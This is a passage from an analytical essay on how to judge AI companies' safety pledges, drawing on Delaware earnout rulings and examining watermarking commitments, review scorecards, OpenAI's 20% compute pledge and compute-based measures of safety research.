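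The sellers challenged three decisions at trial. In April 2020 Alexion moved most of the antibody's funding to other products. Zurn held that this fell short of the promised efforts, but the sellers couldn't show that it had caused a milestone to be missed. Alexion also dropped an intravenous version of the drug. She held that this was not a breach, because delays had shrunk that version's head start over one that patients could inject under the skin, and pursuing both no longer made sense. Alexion's decision to end the whole programme in December 2021 was a breach.

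The court awarded $130 million for the first milestone, which Alexion had reached but not paid for. In June 2025 it added more than $180 million because Alexion had not made the effort it promised (Goodwin's *Delaware Court Awards More Than $180 Million*, 2025). The court discounted the later payments to reflect the chance that the drug would not have earned them (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Calculating Earnout Damages*, 2025). In August 2026 it was still deciding how to calculate interest for the final judgment (Zurn, 2026).

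**Fortis Advisors v. Johnson & Johnson.** Johnson & Johnson (J&J) bought Auris Health, a maker of surgical robots, in 2019 for $3.4 billion up front. It promised up to $2.35 billion more if the robots reached certain milestones, but they reached none (Arnold & Porter's *Efforts and Earnouts*, 2026). The clause was inward-looking, meaning that J&J had to give the robots the effort it normally gave its own priority devices. Instead, J&J made Auris's main robot compete with another surgical robot in its portfolio, then had the team combine the two projects. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that acted for the sellers in the Alexion case, contrasts this with J&J's handling of Velys, one of its own robots.

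The trial court found a breach in 2024, along with fraud over one of the milestones, and awarded more than $1 billion. In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed most of the ruling (*Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC*, 2026). It reversed on the first milestone, worth about $300 million according to *Drafting Guidance from Delaware Supreme Court on Earnouts, Efforts Obligations, and Fraud* (Weinstein, Richter and colleagues). The contract had tied that payment to one type of clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration, which then required a different type. The trial judge had held that the general duty of good faith required J&J to pursue the new route, but the Supreme Court wouldn't add a duty that the parties could have written into the contract themselves. The final judgment was about $811 million, according to Selendy Gay (2026), the sellers' law firm.

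### The evidence courts rely on

Friendly and Zurn each looked at how far the company had cut spending, why, and what comparable companies were doing at the time. Neither calculated the right budget for a beer brand or an antibody. An AI pledge without a stated amount may therefore be easier to judge than it looks, at least when the company makes a large cut. This approach is harder to apply to a company that has always spent too little.

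What staff are allowed to work on can matter as much as how many there are. Some of Alexion's work on manufacturing and delivery devices continued through the 2020 cut, so the programme still had people and money. But the team was told "pencils down" on preparing clinical trials in an internal document, and when new supplies of the drug arrived in September, nobody was ready to start a trial. An AI company could likewise keep a safety team fully staffed but deny it access to the models it needs to study.

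Courts also compare the project with whatever displaced it. Alexion had told investors it would launch ten products by 2023, and it moved money from the antibody to products that could meet that date. Zurn called this an "idiosyncratic corporate initiative" that a typical drug company would not consider. Alexion's competitors all made progress on similar drugs that year, which made it harder for Alexion to blame the pandemic. An AI company that moved its safety researchers to a product launch to impress investors would be in much the same position.

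The reasons a company gives for stopping need checking against its own records. Alexion said it ended the programme because of patients' immune reactions to the drug, the drug's late entry to the market and delays in development. Zurn found that Alexion had known about the reactions before the trial results it blamed. Alexion's plan, written that October, was to continue if the reactions didn't affect safety or efficacy, and the results showed no such effect. An outside consultant saw no scientific reason to stop, and the development team wanted to continue.

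Just before ending the programme, Alexion also cut its internal estimates of the chance of success for the two remaining diseases from 30% and 34% to 10%, as Goodwin notes. Zurn gave the new figures little weight because they came from a subjective calculation that didn't match the trial record.

She found that the decision was better explained by AstraZeneca's takeover of Alexion in July 2021, after which Alexion had to help deliver $500 million in annual savings. But she did not accept the sellers' claim that Alexion had secretly made the decision in September and then built a paper trail to justify it. The sellers didn't need to prove that claim, because an outward-looking clause doesn't depend on the buyer's intent.

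The Alexion trial lasted seven days and had over 3,400 exhibits, including private emails and budget slides. Critics of AI companies rarely have such evidence. They usually see only departures, reorganisations and a company's public explanations, so they can identify a suspicious change more easily than they can prove the reason for it.

### Two yardsticks for "we will invest in safety research"

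Suppose Larkfield AI, the invented company from the earlier example, announces that it "will invest in safety research". It spends 3% of its research budget on this, while similar companies spend about 8%. Its safety projects are small, but it runs them exactly as it runs its most important product research, with the same access to computing power and the same protection from cuts. Larkfield has kept its promise under an inward-looking standard like J&J's, but has fallen well short under an outward-looking one.

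A second invented company, Thornbury, makes the same announcement and spends 15%. A year later it cuts this to 10% to speed up a product launch, without taking anything from its product teams. Thornbury still spends more than its peers, so it probably passes the outward-looking test. It fails the inward-looking test because it took resources from safety research that it would not have taken from a project it considered a priority.

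Thornbury's earlier 15% doesn't settle whether it broke its pledge. Zurn held that Alexion's past conduct was useful evidence but didn't bind the company, because the contract hadn't made past practice the standard. If observers treated each year's spending as a minimum for the next, a cautious company would start low and stay there. The stronger complaint is that Thornbury protected its other work but not its safety research.

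The sentence "we will invest in safety research" doesn't show which standard to judge a company by, but other wording can. The White House signatories promised to "prioritize" research, and a company sets priorities among its own projects, which suggests comparing its safety research with its other work. But the signatories all accepted the same list of commitments, so it is also fair to compare them with one another. Since both readings are defensible, a careful critic would say which one they are using.

 

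Judging a company against its peers has another weakness in a small industry. If every leading company cuts safety research at once, the typical level falls and none of them stands out. With few good comparisons available, Zurn combined evidence about competitors, expert opinion and Alexion's own earlier view of the drug. Observers of AI companies could do the same, but the experts would have to judge what a responsible developer would spend, because actual spending may be too low.

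A company can also defend doing less safety research by saying that the research uses computing power it could otherwise use for its next model. The three American approaches treat this defense differently. Under the clause in Himawan, the company could give full weight to that lost opportunity when deciding how much research to do. Under Alexion's clause, it could give the loss only as much weight as a typical developer would. Under Friendly's reading of best efforts, it would have to give the promised research fair consideration even when other work was more profitable. A company that wants the freedom to put its products first could state that in the pledge, which would show readers how limited the promise is.

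## Provenance tools: how reviewers scored a promise with no target

The companies that made the White House provenance pledge never agreed on how well their tools had to work or when they were due. Every reviewer has therefore had to supply a test, and the verdict depends largely on which test they chose. The pledge should still be one of the easier White House commitments to judge, because a company can demonstrate a watermark it has built, which makes it easier for outsiders to check than a research budget.

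### What the companies built

According to its title in the White House text, the pledge is meant to "enable users to understand if audio or visual content is AI-generated". The companies agreed to mark their own output, develop tools to recognise it, and work with one another and with standards bodies "as appropriate" on a shared technical framework. The marks don't have to identify the user.

Companies have mostly relied on signed metadata and invisible watermarks. Signed metadata is a record of how a file was made and edited, attached to the file with a cryptographic signature that exposes tampering. It usually follows a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that Microsoft co-founded. Google's SynthID watermark adds a signal to an image's pixels, a video's frames or a recording's waveform, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180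 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026). A matching detector looks for that signal. OpenAI uses both methods because metadata carries more information but can be lost, while a watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot.

Google released SynthID for images in August 2023, a month after signing the pledge. By January 2025 it had extended the watermark to audio, video and text. Amazon's Nova image and video generators also embedded invisible watermarks by then, Schrantz (2025) wrote in the company's reply to questions from the Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University. Only the image generator added C2PA metadata. In a reply the institute published with Amazon's, Google described its own tools as "still nascent and case-specific".

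OpenAI began attaching C2PA metadata to images in early 2024 but took longer to adopt SynthID. On 19 May 2026, it announced in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* that it was adding SynthID to images and opening an early version of a public checker. It extended both to audio on 31 July.

Google's own standalone checker followed on 7 October, when Kohli (2026) announced in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* that it would recognise content from Google and some partners. By then, Google counted more than 180 billion items carrying SynthID, but that figure doesn't show what share of all AI-generated media carries a mark. The checker covered four companies at launch. As Rijo (2026) pointed out in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, finding no mark doesn't prove that a person made the file,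 since it may come from a company outside the scheme.

The robustness of these marks is harder to establish. According to Rijo's *Explaining SynthID* (2026), Google designed SynthID to survive cropping, compression, filters and screenshots. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID* adds that this makes the mark far harder for bad actors to remove. Both sources describe what the watermark should do, which is weaker evidence than a measured failure rate.

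The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2024 that OpenAI had developed a watermark for ChatGPT's writing but held it back, amid worries that it would drive users away. This didn't break the White House pledge, which doesn't cover text. On 5 October 2026 OpenAI announced it was extending its provenance work to text in the EU, "to comply with the EU AI Act". The Act's duty to mark AI output covers text, and European lawmakers originally set it to start on 2 August 2026. California chose the same date for its AI Transparency Act, which covers images, video and audio.

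OpenAI attributed the change on text directly to the law. It is less certain that the White House pledge led to the earlier tools, because companies had commercial reasons to build them and had started some of the work before they signed.

### Sixteen companies and thirty indicators

In October 2025, Wang and colleagues published the most thorough review of the White House commitments. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 signatories on each, making 480 judgements. They used only what the companies had published about themselves by 31 December 2024. A company earned a point if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described.

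Two of the researchers independently scored every item using the same scoring sheet and documents, and they agreed on 75.6% of the items. All four then discussed the rest and settled on a score for each. They name the ambiguous wording of the commitments as a main cause of the disagreements.

OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%. The average was 53.3%, and Apple came last with 13.3%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of them scored zero. (The results section of the paper gives 22.9% instead. That is the average if Palantir, which the researchers didn't regard as a frontier developer, gets full marks by default.)

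Provenance averaged 92.2%, the highest of the eight commitments. Its four indicators covered marking audio, marking visual content, building a detection tool and working with industry peers. The scores below come from the fuller version of the paper by Wang and colleagues. The last column shows one of the four indicators that make up the societal-risk score.

| Company | Provenance | Research on societal risks | Point for AI safety research? |
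|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe | 100% | 25% | No |
| Amazon | 100% | 75% | Yes |
| Anthropic | 100% (default) | 50% | Yes |
| Apple | 0% | 50% | Yes |
| Cohere | 100% (default) | 50% | Yes |
| Google | 100% | 100% | Yes |
| IBM | 100% (default) | 50% | Yes |
| Inflection | 100% (default) | 50% | No |
| Meta | 100% | 75% | Yes |
| Microsoft | 100% | 75% | Yes |
| Nvidia | 100% (default) | 25% | Yes |
| OpenAI | 100% | 75% | Yes |
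| Palantir | 100% (default) | 50% | No |
| Salesforce | 100% (default) | 75% | Yes |
| Scale AI | 100% (default) | 25% | Yes |
| Stability AI | 75% | 25% | No |

Eight of the fourteen perfect provenance scores went to companies whose main models didn't generate audio or images. The researchers gave them full marks because they had nothing to watermark. Among the eight companies that did make such models, the average was about 84%, which was higher than for any other commitment. Stability AI lost its point for audio. Apple had said it intended to label AI-generated images in their metadata, but the researchers found no evidence that it had.

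The societal-risk score is also easy to misread, because only one of its four indicators is about AI safety research. The others are whether a company empowers its trust and safety team, advances privacy and protects children. Inflection scored 50% without earning the research point, while Anthropic scored 50% by earning the points for research and child protection.

### What a point can and cannot show

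Wang and colleagues gave the same credit for a small action as for a large one. Google earned its research point for regularly publishing and funding AI safety research, while Scale AI earned the same point for one benchmark that measures dangerous knowledge in models. Google earned its audio point for SynthID, and Meta earned one for introducing AudioSeal, a technique for watermarking AI-generated speech. Meta earned its point for a detection tool by mentioning that it was building tools to identify marked images. Both companies scored 100%, which means that each did something on every indicator, but not necessarily that they did comparable amounts.

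The scores also depended on what counted towards an indicator. OpenAI earned its research point for its Preparedness Framework, a policy for managing risks from its models. Adobe earned none for its work on AI fairness, because the researchers didn't count that as safety research. Both decisions are defensible under the scoring sheet, but the title of the White House commitment mentions research on "avoiding harmful bias and discrimination". A reviewer who started from that title could have given Adobe the point.

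A company also scored zero for work it kept private. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and note that only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. The problem is worst for model-weight security, because a company may have a good reason not to describe its defences. The 17% average therefore can't show whether companies protected their weights badly or didn't disclose how they protected them. The researchers reply that at least one company met each security indicator, so some disclosure must be possible.

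The researchers also gave credit for helpful steps even when a company's other actions worked against the commitment. Meta earned the child-protection point for its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They did this to apply the same baseline to every company, but it means a company could earn its watermarking points for one product while releasing another with no watermark.

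The scoring works best for finding companies that haven't started. If a company makes images and the researchers can find no sign of a watermark, metadata or a detection tool, it is fair to ask the company to explain. A high score is less informative, because the researchers set their threshold at what they called the "minimum viable standard for public accountability". They adopted it because the White House had given them nothing more precise.

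### Two reviews with stricter standards

Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracked AI companies' safety practices, gave a less flattering account a year after the first signing. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, he argued that most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often with weak measures. For example, he said the commitment on bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who report flaws, was so vague that a bounty excluding many problems with models "arguably complies with the commitment". Google, Microsoft and Meta ran programmes that excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards.

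His point also applies to watermarks, although the word "robust" gives critics some basis for objecting to a weak one, unlike anything in the bug-bounty pledge.

Stein-Perlman and Wang's team disagree about OpenAI's bug bounty. Transformer listed it as a failure because it excluded issues with the company's models. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI both bug-bounty points and wrote that it had expanded the programme to include model issues. They cite a 2023 OpenAI announcement that predates Transformer's article, so a later change in the programme doesn't explain the difference. Whoever is right, a yes-or-no score depends heavily on how closely the scorer reads a programme's terms.

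The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) rates a related set of promises, the AI Elections Accord, which 27 technology companies signed in Munich in February 2024. The center's researchers also asked companies about the White House commitments, but the report rates only the accord. The accord's first commitment covers watermarking and metadata, so it overlaps with the provenance pledge, and Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed both. The accord also had no agreed metrics or independent audit.

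The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) used a finer scale than Wang's team did, rating each commitment as met, partly met or not met. Commitments that made no sense for a company's business got "not applicable" instead of full marks, so the chip designer Arm didn't gain from having no content to moderate. The researchers also scrutinized companies more closely where the accord used binding language than where it only suggested actions.

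The Brennan Center accepted companies' statements without verifying them and counted a failure to respond as a failure to meet the commitment. Only 12 of the 27 signatories answered its request for information. Nearly two-thirds of the "not met" ratings went to companies that hadn't submitted a report at all, so the low ratings often reflected unwillingness to answer questions. Ratings also depended on how much detail a company gave. For the same commitment on public education, Google got "partially met" for a report with one general sentence about media literacy and "met" for a letter that listed specific spending and projects.

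The two reviews judged similar evidence about Stability AI differently. Wang and colleagues gave the company the point for working with industry peers, partly because it collaborated with the Content Authenticity Initiative, a coalition that Adobe formed to promote provenance standards. The Brennan Center, assessing a different commitment, criticised the company for citing its membership of the same coalition without describing any concrete contribution. A company can show that it took part by citing its membership, but it needs more evidence to show what it did.

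### OpenAI's record under three tests

OpenAI's provenance work is a useful case because the company had full marks by the end of 2024 but announced major additions in 2026. An observer could ask whether it had taken any action, acted within a reasonable time, or achieved a good enough result.

Wang and colleagues used the any-action test, and OpenAI passed on all four indicators. It had joined C2PA, implemented what the researchers called tamper-resistant watermarking, and built a tool to predict whether an image came from its DALL-E 3 model.

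Other signatories' timing helps in applying the reasonable-time test. Google and Amazon both had invisible watermarks on images within about 18 months of signing, whereas OpenAI took 34 months to add SynthID to its images. But the pledge allowed "provenance and/or watermarking systems", and OpenAI had been attaching metadata since early 2024. Whether OpenAI was on time depends on whether metadata alone is "robust", so an observer has to decide how good the tool had to be before deciding when OpenAI finished.

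Critics could fairly quote OpenAI's own statement that metadata doesn't always survive, but adding a second layer of protection doesn't prove that the first was inadequate.

OpenAI has a weaker defence on audio. Its July 2026 announcement covered audio from ChatGPT and its API, which developers use to build on its models. This suggests that the watermarking Wang's team credited in 2024 hadn't reached those products. Microsoft was watermarking speech from its personal voice feature by the end of 2024, so the technology was available. Three years seems too long unless OpenAI can point to an obstacle that Microsoft didn't face.

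The adequate-result test requires someone to choose a standard. Based on the pledge's title, a reasonable one is that an ordinary person who receives a file can find out whether OpenAI's tools made it, even after it has been compressed or screenshotted. OpenAI's images probably meet this standard now, if the watermark works as designed. A stricter standard would require the watermark to survive deliberate attempts to remove it, and a description of its design isn't enough to show that it would.

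The checker only partly meets the standard. OpenAI says it accepts images, audio files and PDFs, but the list doesn't include video, so it may not help with clips made with Sora, the company's video generator. According to OpenAI's *C2PA in ChatGPT images*, a positive result indicates that the company's tools generated or exported the content. A negative result is much less useful, because the signal may have disappeared or another company's model may have made the file.

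| What OpenAI promised | Any action by the end of 2024 | Reasonable time | Adequate result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark images | Pass | Pass if metadata counts as robust, otherwise late | Probable pass for ordinary edits, unproven against deliberate removal |
| Mark audio | Pass | Probably late | Partial, since only "supported" audio carries the mark |
| Provide a checking tool | Pass | Late if the tool has to be public | Partial, since it finds only OpenAI content whose signal survives |

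OpenAI does best on its promise to work with industry peers. It adopted Google's watermark instead of using a separate one, so a single checker could recognise content from both companies. If all 16 signatories had built their own tools, each could have kept its individual promise, but users would have had to try one checker after another.

Apple shows the opposite pattern. It failed the any-action test, scoring 0% for provenance at the end of 2024, but a reasonable-time test would probably have found no breach because Apple had signed the pledge only five months earlier. That excuse has since weakened, and it is fair to ask Apple why the work has taken so long. In October 2026, more than two years after Apple signed, *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* (Romero, 2026) reported that Google's checker would work with Apple's models "soon".

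## OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power

In July 2023, about two weeks before it signed the White House commitments, OpenAI said it was starting a team called Superalignment to work on superintelligence alignment, the problem of getting AI systems much smarter than people to follow human intentions. It promised this problem "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is processing power, which in practice means access to the specialised chips that train and run AI models.

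OpenAI didn't explain how it would count the 20% or when it would use that computing power, although the number makes the pledge look easier to check than a promise to "prioritize" research.

### What each phrase meant

OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" as of July 2023. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, told 80,000 Hours podcast host Wiblin that August that the phrase covered all the computing power OpenAI could then use or had ordered. The promise was therefore for a fixed amount, which would not grow as OpenAI bought more chips.

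This was easy to miss. The South China Morning Post described the pledge as 20% of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", without the words "to date". Even Wiblin told listeners in his introduction to the interview that the project would get over 20% of the company's computational resources.

"Over the next four years" sets an end date of July 2027, which is also when the team hoped to have solved the problem. The pledge doesn't divide the compute between the years.

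It is also unclear whose work the compute was for. The summary at the top of OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announces the new team and dedicates the 20% "to this effort", which sounds like a budget for the team. Further down, OpenAI dedicated the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and expected "many teams to contribute". Leike told Wiblin that the compute was "not necessarily for this particular team". For example, his team might develop a method, and another team with more experience of large systems might then use much of the compute to scale it up.

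The announcement was clearer about what the new team would research. OpenAI described this research as additional to its existing work on making current models like ChatGPT safer and on risks such as misuse and bias. Leike made the same distinction in an interview with Filan (2023) for *24*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP. He said that aligning OpenAI's current models had become a large project for other teams, while Superalignment would study problems that didn't exist yet.

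### What Fortune's sources described

In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned and OpenAI closed the team. Days later Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported for Fortune that the company had never delivered the compute, citing about six unnamed people familiar with the team's work. They said OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for graphics processing units, the chips used for AI, even though the team's total compute never came close to 20% of what the company had secured by July 2023.

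OpenAI reviewed its compute budget every quarter and allocated the team far less than the promised share. Researchers could also ask for extra "flex" capacity between reviews, but the sources told Kahn that managers routinely rejected the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's requests for comment.

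The sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five told Kahn that access got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, then a board member, voted to fire chief executive Sam Altman and a staff revolt brought Altman back. Another source disputed this and said the problems dated from the team's beginning. Depending on which account is right, OpenAI may have started to keep its promise and then changed course after a power struggle, or it may never have started to keep it.

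Anonymous sources deserve some caution, especially when most seem to share a grievance, but these people had a good reason to withhold their names, since they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. Leike also supported part of the story under his own name, writing after he resigned that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". A bigger limitation is that the sources described one team's budget and couldn't rule out that other teams were using compute on the same problem, although nothing in Kahn's report suggests that any were.

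### The arithmetic of 20%

One source told Kahn that there was never a clear metric for calculating the 20%. The team didn't know whether it meant 20% each year for four years, 5% a year, or perhaps 1% or 2% a year for three years with most of the compute arriving in the fourth.

To compare these readings, suppose that the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of computing in a year. If OpenAI had to reserve a fifth of those chips throughout the four years, it owed 20 units every year. If it owed 20 units in total, it could use 5 a year, or 1, 1, 2 and then 16. The table shows the running total due under each schedule.

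| Schedule | July 2024 | July 2025 | July 2026 | July 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units every year | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| 5 units every year | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| 1, 1, 2 and 16 units | 1 | 2 | 4 | 20 |

When Fortune published its story, the pledge was ten and a half months old. The first schedule required about 17 units by then, so OpenAI was clearly not following it, unless other teams had used a lot of compute on the problem. The second required a little over 4. Kahn's sources put the team far below 20%, but that doesn't show whether it had received 4%. The third required less than 1 unit, which the team could have received through its ordinary budget.

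Even if OpenAI had spent nothing on the problem by May 2024, it could still have supplied all 20 units in the remaining three years. So under the back-loaded schedule, an observer can't conclude that OpenAI has spent too little overall until July 2027. OpenAI didn't commit to instalments, so low spending before that date wouldn't be evidence of a broken promise.

OpenAI's growth makes the problem worse. If its total capacity grows tenfold, to 1,000 units a year, the 20 units it owes are 2% of one year's computing, or about a week's work for all its chips. When someone puts off keeping a promise, it usually becomes obvious before the deadline that they can't finish in time. With this pledge, it may not become obvious until the last few days. Waiting also makes the pledge easier to keep, because 5 units in the first year would have taken 5% of the original capacity, while 16 units in the last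 year would take only 1.6% of the larger one.

Tenfold growth is realistic. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026), by OpenAI's chief financial officer, puts the company's compute at 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 and about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, 9.5 times as much. Those figures measure electrical power, and newer chips do more with each watt. Allowing for that, the research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew around fourfold a year, or sixteenfold over the two years. Growth since the pledge may look somewhat smaller if measured from the compute OpenAI had "secured", because that included chips on order as well as those already running.

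In 2023, one of Wiblin's listeners asked whether OpenAI might be increasing its investment in more capable models much faster than its investment in alignment. Leike replied that the pledge should be compared with OpenAI's previous spending on alignment, and that it was far more than a threefold increase. That is a fair reply to someone who calls the original promise small, but it also confirms that OpenAI never promised that safety research would grow as fast as the rest of the company.

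### How OpenAI restated the pledge

On 22 July 2024 five US senators wrote to Altman about OpenAI's safety and employment practices (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). They first asked whether the company planned to honour its commitment to dedicate "20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety". They also asked what steps it was taking if so, and what percentage it was dedicating if not. The question misstated the pledge. It left out that the 20% applied only to computing power secured by July 2023, which made the amount sound larger, and it replaced superintelligence alignment with AI safety in general.

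Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied nine days later that the company would keep its promise to devote 20% of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years (NDTV, 2024). Altman then posted that OpenAI would give at least 20% of its computing resources to safety work "across the entire company", and that it had said so the previous July.

Altman's account has some support, because OpenAI said in the 2023 announcement that it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI had promised the compute to one research problem and described the safety of current models as separate work. By Altman's account, filtering harmful requests to ChatGPT could count towards the 20%. OpenAI was already doing that kind of work before the pledge, so it might keep a promise of additional research without doing anything new.

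Altman's wording also left out "secured to date". For the example company with 1,000 units a year, someone who read only his post might expect 200 units a year for safety, but the 2023 wording might require only 20 in total. Since Altman presented the post as repeating the earlier promise, it is hard to hold him to the larger figure.

OpenAI does not appear to have published any accounting of the pledge since then. In August 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reported the company's estimate of how much computing its new monitoring requires. That 20% is added on top of other work, and nothing links it to the 2023 pledge, but it does show how much OpenAI could count under the wider version. If the monitoring covered only 100 of the 1,000 units in the example, a 20% overhead would use 20 units, and OpenAI could claim to have met the whole pledge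 without any research on superintelligence.

### Broken, not yet due, or impossible to judge

Critics can argue that OpenAI had broken the pledge in substance by May 2024. Their best support in the wording is that OpenAI said it was "dedicating" the compute, in the present tense, and to dedicate something normally means to set it aside. A company can set compute aside in 2023 even if it doesn't use it until 2027. But if Kahn's sources are right, the main team working on the problem had no reserve to draw on. It had to compete for chips every quarter, and nobody could tell it how large its share was supposed to be.

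The refusals matter more than the low total, because a team that uses little compute may not need more yet. This team kept asking for more, and one source told Kahn that the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. Under the Alexion ruling, promised efforts must be persistent, which counts against OpenAI here. But OpenAI promised the compute for work on a problem, not to a particular team, so the critics' case is incomplete without evidence about what its other teams were doing.

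OpenAI's defenders can answer that the pledge is not yet due. Both the four-year period and the original research plan support them. Leike told Wiblin that none of the team's existing methods was ready to run at large scale. The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research itself, then run it extensively. Leike described the 20% to Filan as an assurance that compute would be available if the team built such a system. He also thought the system should be mostly finished after about three years, so a schedule of 1, 1, 2 and 16 units is close to what he had in mind.

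That defence explains a low total in the first year, but not the refusals. The late spending only made sense if the early research succeeded, and OpenAI was turning down requests from the people doing that research. OpenAI could still meet the total by July 2027, but by then the refusals would have weakened the plan that justified waiting.

Others may conclude that outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI kept the pledge without knowing how much compute it had secured in July 2023, how much it has since used for superintelligence alignment, and which projects count. The announcement contains none of this information. Friar's figure of 0.2 gigawatts gives a rough idea of the amount secured, but it covers all of 2023 and doesn't show how much compute was on order.

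This is a good reason to doubt anyone who claims to know the exact shortfall. The question is still worth pursuing, because OpenAI has the records and could publish the base, the amount spent and its rules for counting. The senators asked for much of this in 2024. If OpenAI still hasn't published it when the four years end in July 2027, observers could reasonably treat the pledge as unmet, since the company could no longer answer that it has time left.

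On the evidence so far, the critics have the better case about OpenAI's conduct in the first year. Kahn's sources give good grounds for saying that OpenAI did not set aside a fifth of its compute for the team that most readers thought would get it. But they don't show that OpenAI missed a deadline, because the only date in the pledge was still three years away, so the defenders have the better case about the total.

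## Measuring the effort AI companies put into safety research

Only OpenAI has the records needed to check whether it kept its 20% pledge, and the same is true of any company that promises to invest in safety research. An outsider who suspects neglect can look at computing power, staff, money and publications. None of these measures effort directly, and most can rise while the promised research stalls.

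### Computing power

Compute is an attractive measure because modern AI research depends on it and chips are easier to count than ideas. Anthropic called it "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D [research and development] process" (reported in Wheatley 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). But only the company can see what it uses each chip for.

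On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate that about 6% of its AI R&D compute had gone to safety research between 13 and 20 July. The estimate appeared in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposed tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a developer divides its compute. Days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on leading developers to coordinate a slowdown.

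According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic's 6% estimate leaves out work that improves a model's abilities as well as its safety. It also leaves out the compute that runs safety classifiers, which are models that screen for dangerous use. Anthropic therefore called the estimate conservative. It added that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the share doesn't directly represent its total safety effort. These points are fair, and they all suggest that the real effort is larger than 6%, but a reader can't tell whether it is slightly or several times larger.

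One week is also a poor sample. Suppose a company uses 6 units of compute on safety research and 94 on other research, including 40 on one big training run. When the run ends and those chips go to customers, the safety share rises from 6% to 10% although nobody has done any more safety work. Data from one week can't show whether Anthropic's share was rising or falling, which matters more than its level to someone looking for neglect.

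Growth in total compute also complicates the trend. According to Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Anthropic's compute spending doubled about every six months between mid-2025 and mid-2026. If a company's compute doubled while its safety share fell from 6% to 4%, it would still be using a third more compute on safety than before. The company could say it had kept a promise to "invest" in safety research, but it would find that harder to say of a promise to "prioritize" the research, because safety's share had fallen.

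The 6% is a share of research compute, and Anthropic also uses a lot of compute to serve customers. Gan estimates that serving paying customers accounts for at most 27% to 38% of Anthropic's compute spending. If all the rest went to research, safety research would be roughly 4% of the total, although this calculation combines one week of compute use with spending over a longer period. OpenAI's 2023 pledge was for a share of all the compute it had secured, so 4% is a fairer comparison than 6%.

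Reports differ on a second number in Anthropic's disclosure. According to IT之家 and a Korean summary, Junghwan Park's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), safety work used about 12% of the compute for AI-led research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reported that AI-led research made up 12% of all research compute. The first reading is more likely because the two more detailed accounts agree on it. It would mean that safety gets a larger share of compute in AI-led research than in Anthropic's research as a whole.

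Park notes that outsiders could check the compute figures only if the company published its category definitions alongside the numbers and someone re-sorted a random sample of the work. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, and to have them monitor measurements like these. The public may still see little of what they find. The nonprofit evaluator METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk.

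### OpenAI's 20% for monitoring

A month before Anthropic's disclosure, OpenAI estimated that its new safety monitoring added about 20% in compute. The two companies' figures measure different things, so they don't show that OpenAI devotes three times as much to safety as Anthropic.

OpenAI's figure is an overhead on the monitored work, which Constantin describes as the riskiest. It doesn't show how much of OpenAI's research is monitored, so nobody can convert it into a share of all research compute.

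The two companies also counted different activities. Monitoring means running existing safeguards, while research means trying to develop better ones. Anthropic counted research and left out its safety classifiers, so its 6% excludes much of the kind of work included in OpenAI's 20%. A company that monitored every training run but did no safety research could report 20% by OpenAI's method and 0% by Anthropic's.

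### Staff

A count of safety staff would be easy to understand, and companies could produce one quickly, but outsiders have to estimate it from job titles, author lists and announcements. Nobody appears to have published an independent count of safety staff at the leading companies for 2025 or 2026, so the best evidence comes from staff transfers the companies announce.

Anthropic transferred about 150 product engineers to security during 2026. On 30 November it announced a transfer of more than 100 technical staff and a delay in training its next model. A company that moves people away from products gives up some product work, so these moves are better evidence of its priorities than a statement that safety matters. Alexion did the opposite when it moved money from its antibody to products it could launch sooner.

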